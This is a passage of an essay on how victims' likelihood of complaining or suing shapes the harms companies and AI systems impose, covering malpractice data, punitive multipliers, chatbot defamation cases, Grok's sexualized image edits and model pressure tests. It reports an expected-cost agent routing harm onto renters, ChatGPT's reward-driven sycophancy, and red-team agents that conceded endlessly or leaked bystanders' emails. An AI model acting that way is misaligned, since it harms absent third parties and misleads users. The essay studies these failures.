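In *Do the poor sue more?*, Burstin, Johnson and colleagues (1993) drew on about 31,000 hospital records from New York State in 1984. They matched each of 51 patients who had filed malpractice claims with five who had not, pairing injured patients with injured patients. After they adjusted for the severity of injury, poor patients' odds of having filed a claim were about a fifth of those for better-off patients, and uninsured patients' odds were about a tenth of those for insured patients. Among the injured, elderly patients were also less likely to claim. With only 51 claimants, the direction of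 these results is clearer than their size, and the true odds ratio for poor patients could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.8. Burstin told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that one purpose of the study was to dispel the myth that poor and uninsured patients are litigious.

Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, found something similar in a less litigious part of the country. Physicians reviewed 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and identified 161 injuries due to negligence, about 97 percent of which did not lead to a claim. The researchers compared the 109 negligently injured patients in Colorado who had not claimed with 256 people there who had. The odds of not claiming were about seven times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44. Compared with privately insured patients, the odds were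 about three and a half times as high for those on Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) and for those on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes).

The evidence on income itself was weaker. Poor and low-income patients had about twice the odds of not claiming, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out there being no difference. Studdert and colleagues also inferred income from patients' ages and zip codes. The Medicaid result is firmer evidence that poverty matters, although people on Medicaid may differ from other patients in ways the study did not measure.

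Damages based on lost earnings could explain part of this. American injury lawyers commonly work for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the client recovers. Studdert and colleagues point out that lost income often makes up a significant part of a malpractice award, so a lawyer can earn more from clients with steady incomes. An elderly client may have no earnings to lose and fewer years of life over which to claim. At the time, federal rules also barred most publicly funded legal services lawyers from taking such cases, and these were often the only lawyers in poor neighborhoods.

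Low earnings can therefore reduce q as well as L. In the truck example, the renters' chance of retaliating stayed at 5 percent, so halving their damages from 300 to 150 reduced the company's expected cost from 15 to 7.5. But a lawyer who would have taken the case for a share of 300 might refuse it for a share of 150. If that reduced the renters' chance of retaliating to 2 percent, the expected cost would fall to 3.

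A complaint costs much less than a lawsuit and doesn't depend on the complainant's earnings. Even so, in *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, a survey about Britain's National Health Service, only 17.0 percent of the people who reported harm had made a formal complaint, and 2.1 percent had made a legal claim. People aged 65 or over were less likely to take formal action, and people with degrees were more likely. A company that counted complaints instead of lawsuits would hear from more people, but still less from some groups than from others.

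The strongest evidence that poor people sometimes claim at least as often as richer people comes from New York City. In *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, Helland and Klerman (2024) used reports that lawyers working for contingent fees had to file when they closed a case, even if it never reached court. Between 2003 and 2013, residents of poorer zip codes made more claims for personal injury and property damage. Each additional $10,000 in median household income was associated with about 0.34 fewer claims per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 3.55. The difference almost disappeared for recoveries above $100,000. Helland and Klerman conclude that contingent fees have at least partly solved the problem of access to justice for these claims.

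They even found more malpractice claims in poorer areas, contrary to both hospital studies. But they could identify a malpractice case only if the insurer sold nothing but malpractice cover, and they suggest that such insurers may tend to cover doctors who treat poorer patients. New York City may also be unusual. And because they knew incomes only by zip code, better-off people in poor areas could in principle have made many of the claims.

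More important for the expected-cost rule, Helland and Klerman counted claims per resident, while q is the chance that someone claims after being harmed. A poor district can produce more claims because more people get hurt there, even if each injured person is less likely to claim. Helland and Klerman agree that poor people are more likely to be injured. When they controlled for motor vehicle injuries, most of their estimates of the income difference fell by half or more, though they warn that motor vehicle injuries are a poor measure of injuries in general in a city where few people drive. The hospital studies started with injuries and so come closer to measuring q, but they are older and smaller.

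The New York results make it hard to assume that poor people rarely sue over ordinary accidents. If a truck hits a renter on route B, a lawyer may take the case as readily as a suburban resident's, especially if the injuries are serious. A renter whose asthma gets worse would have more trouble finding a lawyer, because someone would have to show that this company's trucks were responsible. A 5 percent chance of retaliation is therefore more plausible for the fumes than for the collision, and an agent following the expected-cost rule would have more reason to avoid accidents than pollution.

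### Multiplying damages by 1/q

When injurers sometimes escape liability, economists who study law typically recommend setting the award at the harm multiplied by 1/q, where q is the chance that the injurer is held liable. An injurer held liable in only one case out of four should therefore pay four times the harm in that case. Craswell traces the idea to the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria and to Jeremy Bentham, and credits its modern prominence to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply it to awards that go beyond compensation. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

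In the truck example, the suburb's award would be 100 × 1/0.6, or about 167, and the renters' award would be 300 × 1/0.05, or 6,000. The expected costs would then be 0.6 × 167 = 100 and 0.05 × 6,000 = 300, which equal the original harms. The agent would switch to route A, even though it still considers only the company's costs.

The multiplier has to differ for each group. If the law tripled all damages, as American antitrust law does, the expected costs would be 180 and 45, and the agent would still choose route B. Craswell notes that few legal systems, if any, calculate a multiplier case by case. Most ordinary civil suits award only compensation.

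The multipliers can also be very large. Only about 2.5 percent of the negligent injuries in Utah and Colorado led to a claim, so the multiplier for them would be at least 40. American law makes awards of that size difficult. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2010) criticizes the US Supreme Court for treating ten times compensatory damages as a ceiling on punitive damages, which he thinks makes no economic sense. The renters would need punitive damages of 19 times their compensation. With the ceiling, their total award would be 3,300 instead of 6,000, and the company's expected cost would be 165, which is still enough to make the agent choose route A. But if the renters' chance were 2 percent, the expected cost would be 66, and the agent would choose route B again.

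The Supreme Court set a much lower limit for maritime cases in Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker, which arose from the Exxon Valdez spill. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* explains that punitive damages in those cases may not exceed compensatory damages. A similar limit in road traffic cases would reduce the renters' award to 600 and the company's expected cost to 30.

Miceli and Stone (2010) write in *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* that courts deciding on punitive damages look mainly at the injurer's state of mind, such as whether the act was malicious, and regularly neglect the chance that the injurer will escape liability. They cite a survey of state courts in the early 1990s in which only 6 percent of the cases that plaintiffs won involved punitive damages. A court might find no malice in a company whose software quietly sends trucks past renters' homes.

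Miceli and Stone also give a reason to keep awards below the full multiplier. Larger awards make more victims willing to sue. This helps the renters, because a lawyer who would refuse their case for a share of 300 may take it for a share of 6,000, which raises q. But every additional lawsuit costs money, and eventually those costs outweigh the benefit of further deterrence. In their model, the best level of punitive damages therefore leaves injurers taking somewhat too little care.

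Companies may not respond to punitive damages as the theory predicts. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) compared US states with and without punitive damages on measures such as accident rates, chemical spills and medical malpractice injuries, and found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect. This is a serious objection to the current system but weaker evidence against the multiplier, because courts seldom set punitive damages according to the chance that a company escapes liability. A program that calculates q × L would respond to a larger award as the theory assumes, if someone updated its figure for L.

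Even a perfect multiplier is meant to deter harm rather than compensate everyone who suffers it. If one renter in 20 wins 20 times her loss, the company has the right incentive, but the other 19 may receive nothing.

The multiplier fails when q is zero. Miceli and Stone's formula requires punitive damages to grow without limit as q approaches zero, and at zero the multiplier is undefined. No court hears the case, so the size of the potential award is irrelevant. This happens when people never learn what harmed them, or fall ill so long afterward that nobody can identify the cause. Unless a regulator or someone else acts for them, their injuries add nothing to the company's costs.

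A developer has an easier solution than a court. Multiplying an expected cost of q × H by 1/q gives H, the harm itself, so the developer can leave out q and have the agent count the harm on each route directly. This also works for people whose q is zero, but the agent would need an estimate of harm that doesn't come from complaints or lawsuits.

### When the expected-cost rule does no damage

The expected-cost rule ranks options in the same order as total harm if q × L is the same fraction of the harm for everyone. If every group could expect to recover a fifth of what it lost, routes A and B would have expected costs of 20 and 60, and the agent would choose A, the less harmful route. The agent would no longer favor the suburb, but it would still spend too little on precautions, like the firm in Craswell's example.

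In a choice between only two groups, the group facing greater harm can be protected even if it is less likely than the other to make the company pay. If damages equal harm, the agent will choose route A when the renters' chance of making the company pay is slightly more than 20 percent, even though the suburb's chance is 60 percent, because the renters' harm is greater.

The rule can still favor the more harmful option when people become more likely to retaliate as their losses grow. Suppose someone who loses 100 is certain to sue, while someone who loses 10 has a 10 percent chance of suing. Harming one person by 100 then has an expected cost of 100. Harming 50 people by 10 each has an expected cost of only 50, although it does five times as much harm in total. An agent that follows the rule will therefore spread harm thinly across people who each have little reason to sue.

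In the medical studies, worse harm leads to more claims, but not proportionally. In Utah and Colorado, the probability of a claim was 2.5 percent after all negligent injuries and 3.8 percent after those that caused significant or major disability. People in the British survey who reported a severe impact had about two and a half times the odds of taking formal action. But older people were less likely to act in both studies, so a serious injury could still carry less risk of retaliation for the decision-maker if the patient was old.

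Some people also file claims when nobody has wronged them. Studdert and colleagues matched 18 claims to the hospital records they reviewed, and found no discernible negligence in 14 of them and no injury from treatment in 10. The sample is small, and records can omit mistakes. But a hospital that weighed only its expected costs would take these claimants into account while ignoring most of the patients it had negligently injured.

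According to Craswell, an injurer can sometimes have the right incentive without any multiplier. Courts are usually more likely to punish serious violations than marginal ones, so an injurer who behaves better may reduce both the size of an award and the chance of having to pay it. Suppose changing the plant's operations also reduced the firm's chance of being liable from 25 to 10 percent. Its expected liability would fall from $15,000 to $5,000, and the $10,000 saving would equal the reduction in expected damage.

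That helps when the chance of punishment depends on how badly the injurer behaves. In the truck example, the chance depends on who lives beside the road, so the company can reduce its expected costs by choosing different victims, without making its trucks any safer.

This advantage would disappear if the company had to compensate every household for the harm its trucks did, whether or not anyone complained, because q would then be 1 for both districts and L would equal the harm. Studdert and colleagues discuss no-fault compensation for medical injuries, which would come closer to this because patients would not have to prove negligence. They thought it was technically and economically feasible, but that American politicians might not seriously consider it without another malpractice crisis.

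## How complaints and lawsuits shape AI systems

The truck-routing agent put the renters at risk because its developer had told it to minimize the company's expected costs. Few chatbots are given such an instruction, and none has money or a career to lose if someone sues. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the usual ways of motivating human agents, such as profit shares and fines, rely on people's concern for their own finances. An AI agent has no such concern unless a developer builds it in. Kolt thinks building it in might make matters worse, because the agent's interests could then conflict with those of the person it works for.

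Kolt also notes that AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A chatbot can invent a criminal record for a senator or a plumber, regardless of which of them might sue. But the company that runs it faces lawsuits, regulators and unhappy customers, and these pressures can change the chatbot's behavior by influencing which mistakes employees fix and what they train the next version on.

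### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever the name David Mayer came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter was stopping the model's output. The names did not trigger the error in OpenAI's API, which other developers use to access its models, so OpenAI seems to have changed the product around the model rather than the model itself.

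Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT claimed he was among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he was the person who had reported the bribes. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica, the company met that deadline in April 2023 by agreeing to block the false claims, and the name filter may date from then.

Turley, an American law professor, had written publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him. In 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, he said that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, a lawyer who sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, had explained on social media how people can use European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data about them deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded to his own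 deletion request by blocking his name.

The other names fit this explanation less well. Techdirt reports that Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, and that nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT could still write his name. OpenAI did not explain the list. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the company said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed that block.

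Techdirt argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way for an AI company to avoid nuisance legal threats. That is plausible for Hood, but for the others it is an inference from whose names were blocked. If Techdirt is right, a credible complaint leads the company to block one name, while people who never complain get no such rule, even when ChatGPT invents things about them.

Some people harmed by a chatbot's false statements can't complain because they never see the statements, which appear in strangers' conversations. Fortune (2023) reports that Hood, a mayor, found out about ChatGPT's false bribery claim from members of the public. A plumber, who is less likely to have people look him up and tell him what they find, might lose a job because a customer asked ChatGPT about him, and never learn why.

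OpenAI may also have had a reason unrelated to lawsuits to start with well-known people. More users ask about them, so a false claim about a mayor may reach more people and do more damage. The Wall Street Journal reports that anyone may ask OpenAI to remove or limit access to data about them. In principle, the plumber can therefore make the same request as the professor, but he would need to know that there was something to remove.

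The block was a crude remedy even for those who got it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes recourse, which stops a harm, from repair, which corrects it. The block stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but also from explaining that he had exposed the crime. It affected everyone else with a blocked name too, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

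### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns online against companies' diversity programs. In August 2024, while he was campaigning against Harley-Davidson, a dealership posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot made false claims about him. Parvini (2025) reports in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* that the chatbot had said he was at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, when he says he was in Tennessee. His lawsuit states that he contacted Meta's executives and lawyers, and that Meta let the chatbot repeat the claims for months before removing his name from its written answers.

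The complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) alleges that, despite the earlier fix, a new voice feature was telling users in April 2025 that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and had promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck sued that month for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologized to him publicly on X and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

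Starbuck and Meta had settled his defamation lawsuit by 8 August 2025. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots invent. LegalReader's *Anti-DEI Conservative Settles Defamation Lawsuit with Meta* (2025) says he was to work with the company's product policy team. Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* reports that Meta would not discuss any payment or say whether it had other such advisers.

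A person defamed by a chatbot has a reasonable claim to a correction, and perhaps to damages. Starbuck also got a say in how the system treats political questions, which affects many people who were not party to his case. Someone the chatbot had falsely accused of shoplifting might have suffered just as much, but probably could not have reached Meta's executives, let alone advised them.

Starbuck said he wanted to fix the problem for everybody, and reducing hallucinations generally would protect people who never sued. Meta may also have wanted a conservative adviser regardless of the lawsuit. Duffy describes Meta's wider shift to the right that year, which included ending its fact-checking partnerships. Duffy also describes a July 2025 order from President Trump that barred federal agencies from buying AI systems with ideological bias.

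American courts have not settled how far companies are liable for their chatbots' statements. Starbuck later sued Google as well, and in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss, which lets the suit continue but does not find Google liable. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left several new questions open, including Starbuck's allegation, based on what the chatbot itself told him, that Google had deliberately built in bias against him. While the law is this uncertain, a company may prefer to satisfy a well-funded claimant rather than risk a precedent that others could use.

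### Whose pressure preceded the changes to Grok

Most of the people whom users digitally undressed with Grok in early 2026 had no direct way to reach an executive. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers requests publicly on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit other people's pictures with Grok, and many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

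Women complained on X from the start. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general also announced an investigation on 14 January. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters who tested Grok could still obtain sexualized images of people, even when they told it that those people had not consented.

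The women therefore waited about three weeks after the editing feature arrived, or about eight months after journalists first reported, in May 2025, that Grok would meet similar requests. Starbuck waited longer, a year from finding the false claims to settling, so these cases do not show that companies always serve powerful people sooner. But Grok was also causing harm on a much larger scale.

The changes differ more clearly in how they came about. Hood and Starbuck pressed their own claims, through lawyers and a large following, and got remedies that named them. The women in the pictures got a general rule after governments threatened X with fines and lost markets. Governments had good reason to notice, because the images were public and anyone could see what was wrong with them. A chatbot that made such pictures only in private conversations might have drawn no investigation, since the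 women would not have known about them.

These cases have no control group, so nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done about Hood if he had been a retired clerk, or how long X would have waited if no regulator had acted. The cases are also known because they made the news, so they provide little evidence about complaints that companies handled quietly and well, or ignored.

### Extra review for prominent accounts

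Meta treated prominent people differently long before it had a chatbot. Under its cross-check program, when Facebook's or Instagram's systems flagged a post from a listed account, Meta often left the post up until additional reviewers had looked at it, while an ordinary user's post could be removed at once. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the program had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. In 2019, the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who accused him of rape. His cross-check status delayed their removal, and tens of millions of people saw the post before it was taken down.

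Extra review can be justified because moderation software makes many mistakes, and wrongly deleting a news report deprives far more readers than wrongly deleting a holiday photograph. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, accepted that some second check was necessary. But in its 2022 opinion on cross-check, the Board found that the program seemed more directly structured to satisfy business concerns than to meet Meta's stated commitment to human rights. Reviewers took more than five days on average to decide about a listed user's post, and harmful posts could stay up in the meantime.

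The account holder's importance to Meta determined how cautiously the moderation system acted. The person in the picture had no comparable status. A system that gives extra care only to the poster protects the party who might embarrass the company over a wrongful deletion, while someone else bears the harm of leaving the post up.

The board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta keep decisions about the lists separate from its business interests and hide the most severe violations while reviewers considered them. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them at least in part, though it refused to label the listed accounts publicly. In January 2025 it changed its moderation more broadly. Its automated systems would look for illegal content and severe violations, but Meta would wait for a user report before acting on less severe ones. This gives people who don't know about a post, or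 don't expect a report to help, less protection than searching for all violations would.

### Feedback from users

Companies also learn from people who are simply dissatisfied. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that raise a score, called a reward signal, which they can base partly on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that weakened another signal which had been limiting flattery.

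OpenAI's account does not suggest that paying users' ratings counted for more than other people's, but money can still bring influence. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* observes that large business customers can have notable influence over the companies that supply AI models, while individual consumers mostly shape the market through their combined behavior. For example, a bank with thousands of licenses has more leverage when it asks for a change before renewing its contract than a single subscriber has by canceling.

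User feedback leaves out people who don't use the product. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot to draft a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before the lease ends. If the letter works, the landlord may give it a thumbs-up, but the tenant, who may have had a legal right to stay, can't rate it. Training on many such ratings could make the chatbot better at writing letters that landlords like, even though the ratings don't reflect what happened to the tenants.

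Even without a threat from anybody, a developer who sincerely wants to help users can build a system that neglects outsiders, because users' satisfaction is easy to record and outsiders' losses usually aren't. The developer can add other signals, such as reviewers' judgments of how an answer would affect third parties. OpenAI's experience suggests that the balance between signals then matters a great deal.

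### Complaint records as training data

City governments rely on residents to report fallen trees, potholes and flooded basements. A program that used these reports to predict where problems occur would have to separate how common problems are from how often residents report them. Two neighborhoods may produce the same low number of reports, one because it has few fallen trees and the other because its residents seldom call.

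Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024), in *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate them with duplicate reports. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows that the tree is there. Any further reports about it, up to the time the city deals with it, reveal how often residents report a problem that certainly exists. If the average tree attracts two more reports in ten days, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day:

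reporting rate = further reports ÷ days observed

average delay before the first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

The average delay would then be five days. In a neighborhood with a third of that reporting rate, it would be 15 days, and a branch hanging over a pavement would have ten more days to fall on someone before the city heard about it. The method assumes that people report at about the same rate before and after the first report. If residents stop calling because they assume a neighbor already has, the method will overestimate the delay.

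Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports made to New York City's parks department and more than 900,000 made to two Chicago departments. Even after they adjusted for incident type, some neighborhoods reported about three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting rates were higher in neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates, more white residents and greater population density. These are associations between neighborhoods, so they don't show which characteristics caused people to report sooner, or that any particular low-income resident reported late.

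The effect on an AI system depends on what its developer uses the reports for. A system that sorts incoming reports by danger would rank two equally dangerous fallen trees the same, though the tree in the neighborhood that was slower to report would already have been lying there longer. A system that learns from past reports where to send inspectors would do worse, because it would send more of them to neighborhoods that call often. If the developer then retrained the system on the inspectors' findings, neighborhoods that call less would look even safer.

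Better modeling can correct for some under-reporting. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) examines reports of flooding after storms in New York. Flooding tends to affect adjacent areas together, so an area with no reports has probably flooded if most of the areas around it have reported flooding. The model estimated the probability of flooding separately from the probability of reporting. It predicted later reports more accurately than models that ignored under-reporting, and its recommended inspections covered non-white and lower-income residents more fairly.

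Correcting the records therefore improved both accuracy and fairness, which gives a city a practical reason to do it. The correction works for floods because a model can use the way water spreads to infer where floods went unreported. A chatbot's false claim about one person doesn't help predict false claims about the neighbors, so a company that trained a model on its own defamation complaints would have no similar way to infer who had been harmed but had not complained.

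### Objectives that penalize contested decisions

An organization can also train a system to avoid decisions that fail under review. This often seems sensible, since an insurer doesn't want to deny claims that patients win on appeal, and a tax agency doesn't want to audit people who turn out to owe nothing. But a success rate includes both decisions that were right and decisions that survived only because the people affected had no means to challenge them.

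Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined how the choice of objective affects whom the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers inferred it from names and places of residence. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. An important cause was a racial difference in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes.

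To find out why, the researchers built their own models for selecting returns, each with a different goal. A model designed to find the largest amounts of unreported tax did not select Black taxpayers for audit at higher rates than others. The disparity tended to grow when a model was designed to minimize the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no adjustment to the tax owed. It also grew when the model focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax, and when the IRS limited how many complex returns the model could select.

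Those objectives favor audits likely to find an error, even a small one, over audits that might find a large one. The IRS can check many credit claims by mail, while a complicated business return needs an experienced examiner and may belong to someone with an accountant and a lawyer. If a credit claimant doesn't answer the letter, perhaps because she has moved or can't find her child's school records, the IRS can refuse the credit. The audit then counts as a change to the return, although nobody has established that she was ineligible.

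The study by Elzayn and colleagues is evidence that an apparently neutral measure of success can put more of the burden on a group that the software never identifies. It is weaker evidence that the IRS avoids taxpayers who fight back, which the study did not test. Limited budgets and pressure to reduce wrongly paid credits could produce the same pattern. After an early version appeared in 2023, the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the finding of a disparity. The agency later announced that it would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people claiming the credit.

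Public pressure led to that change, which helped people who had mostly not complained. A claimant who received an audit letter knew about her own case but not the difference in audit rates, which emerged only when researchers obtained the agency's data.

### Pressure that protected people who had not complained

Advertisers on Facebook chose an audience for their housing advertisements, and Meta's software then decided which members of that audience would see each one. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused the company of discrimination in both stages. A family that never saw an advertisement for an apartment could hardly complain, because it had no way to know that other families had seen it.

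In June 2022 Meta settled a Fair Housing Act lawsuit with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to stop offering a tool that found audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it. An outside reviewer would check the results. The civil penalty of $115,054 was the maximum under the Act but trivial for Meta. The penalty alone would have given Meta little reason to rebuild its software, but the settlement required the change and a court could enforce it.

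The law therefore made the system's design account for a group that had almost no chance of retaliating. A regulator could bring the case without waiting for an injured family to come forward, and the remedy applied to everyone who might see a housing advertisement. Civil rights organizations had also sued, and academic researchers had bought test advertisements to measure who the software showed them to. The families depended on these allies, as Alaskans had depended on their state government after the oil spill.

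The law behind the settlement also limited its protection. The Fair Housing Act covers characteristics such as race, sex and disability, but not low income itself. If the software withheld apartment listings from poor people of every race at the same rate, the settlement would give Meta no reason to correct it.

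## What tests of language models show about pressure, status and need

Complaints, lawsuits and regulators influence AI systems by changing what companies build. People also make competing claims on a finished language model, and researchers can test how it responds.

A model could neglect powerless people by giving in to whoever presses hardest, by favoring people of high status, or by giving less weight to anyone who isn't in the conversation. A model may have one of these tendencies without the others, and they don't always favor the powerful. A stranger with no money can press hard, a famous professor can ask politely, and a chief executive is absent when an employee complains about her to a chatbot. Researchers have mostly tested the tendencies separately, and some of the results are evidence against the concern that models neglect powerless people.

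### Agents that gave in to pressure

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) presents eleven case studies from the experiment and some of the failed attempts. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an email account, files it could edit, access to a Discord chat server, and an owner who had set it up.

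One agent, Ash, posted an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained on the server that this violated privacy. Ash apologized and offered to remove the name, but the researcher dismissed the offer and kept demanding more. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server. It also told other users, who had no part in the dispute, that it was done responding.

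Ash made some concessions but refused to delete its whole memory file. When its owner told it to stay on the server, it agreed immediately. The owner's authority outweighed the researcher's persistence, but only once the owner noticed the dispute and intervened.

The researcher's grievance was legitimate, because Ash had published the name without asking. People wronged by an AI system should be able to get it to change something, and deleting all the names also helped the researchers who hadn't complained. Ash's mistake was to keep making larger concessions with no sense of when it had done enough. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible.

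The researcher could embarrass Ash in front of other users but could not fine it or shut it down. In the salience model's terms, the complaint relied more on urgency and a partly legitimate claim than on power, so someone without money or a lawyer could have pressed Ash the same way. That person would still have needed to know about the post and be able to write to the agent.

In another case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner said that time was running out and got a list of 124 emails from Ash, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. Ash then handed over the text of nine unrelated emails. By giving in to one person, Ash disclosed emails written by people who were not in the conversation, didn't know about the request, and could not object.

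Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents by default satisfy whoever is speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". They attribute this to agents lacking a stakeholder model, meaning a representation of whom the agent serves, whom it deals with, whom its actions might affect, and what it owes each of them. Of urgency, recency and coercion, only coercion is a form of power in the salience model, so the cases are better evidence that agents yield to pressure than that they favor powerful people.

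They also can't show how often agents yield. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single success can demonstrate, and say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. The agents resisted some attempts. One refused to forge an email sender's address, and another would not alter stored emails despite repeated persuasion. Two agents rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner, although Shapira and colleagues thought the agents' way of checking was circular. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, so its long series of concessions is evidence about only one model in one quarrel.

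### Whether models follow good moral pressure more than bad

A model that never gave in to pressure would be no use to someone with a justified complaint. Ideally, a model would change its answer when pressed toward a better one and otherwise keep it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, did this.

They used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They compared a model's first answer with its answer after a nudge, a sentence saying that experts or most people favored one option. The nudge gave no reason for that view. Kim and Flanigan then calculated:

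beneficial rate = share of wrong first answers that the model corrected after a nudge toward the right one

harmful rate = share of right first answers that the model abandoned after a nudge toward the wrong one

compliance asymmetry = beneficial rate ÷ harmful rate

A ratio above 1 means the model follows good nudges more readily than bad ones. With strongly worded nudges, the ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions but only 1.04 for moral ones. GPT-4o, for example, corrected 20.9 percent of its wrong factual answers and abandoned 6.4 percent of its right ones. For moral questions, the figures were 15.3 and 13.1 percent. Models differed greatly in how easily nudges changed their answers. Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 10.4 percent of its right moral answers after a misleading nudge, while GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 percent.

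Kim and Flanigan call this moral compliance direction-blind, but the models' baseline could also explain it. Before any nudge, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it has no basis for distinguishing a helpful nudge from a misleading one. Both contradict its first answer, so a ratio near 1 would be expected.

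Kim and Flanigan checked whether uncertainty explained why models abandoned moral answers more often than factual ones, and it did not seem to. Among answers that models gave with high confidence, misleading nudges changed 41.2 percent of the moral ones and 19.3 percent of the factual ones. But a model can be confident in answers that match the benchmark only half the time. This low agreement may also mean the two-option format suited the moral questions badly. The study is good evidence that models often change a moral answer because somebody claims expert or majority support for another one, and weaker evidence that they can't recognize when the suggested answer is right.

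Expert support is closer to normative power than to a threat, and it influenced the models more than majority support did. This could matter in a dispute between a company that can cite its consultants and tenants who have no experts to cite. However, Kim and Flanigan did not give the models disputes between named parties, and none of their nudges included a threat to sue.

Telling models to judge independently of what other people thought reduced the harmful rate for moral questions from 37.1 to 16.3 percent, but the beneficial rate fell almost as much, from 36.8 to 17.2 percent. A business that gave its complaints chatbot such an instruction so that customers could not bully it might therefore make it less responsive to customers who were right. Asking models to reason before answering raised both rates to about 51 percent.

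### Requests from rich and poor countries

Kim and Flanigan's nudges mentioned experts but did not vary who was making a claim. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan varied this in *Need or Reputation?* (2026). They asked five models to play a professor who receives emails from other academics requesting a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV.

In a pilot, AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model one request at a time, from someone in either the Global North or the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer parts of the world. Every model approved every request. That is reassuring about ordinary emails, but the pilot could not show whom a model would favor if it had to turn someone away. The researchers therefore switched to a forced choice, in which two people made the same request and the model could grant only one.

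The experiment paired each of 32 Global North countries with each of 80 Global South countries, for a total of 2,560 pairs. Every pair was tested with all three resources and four academic ranks, and with the two requesters in both orders to see whether the first had an advantage. The full experiment needed 307,200 prompts. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the Global South requester. The first two columns of figures are medians across the combinations of resource and rank, and the third is the mean over both orders.

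| Model | North listed first | South listed first | Both orders | Estimate if the countries had equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
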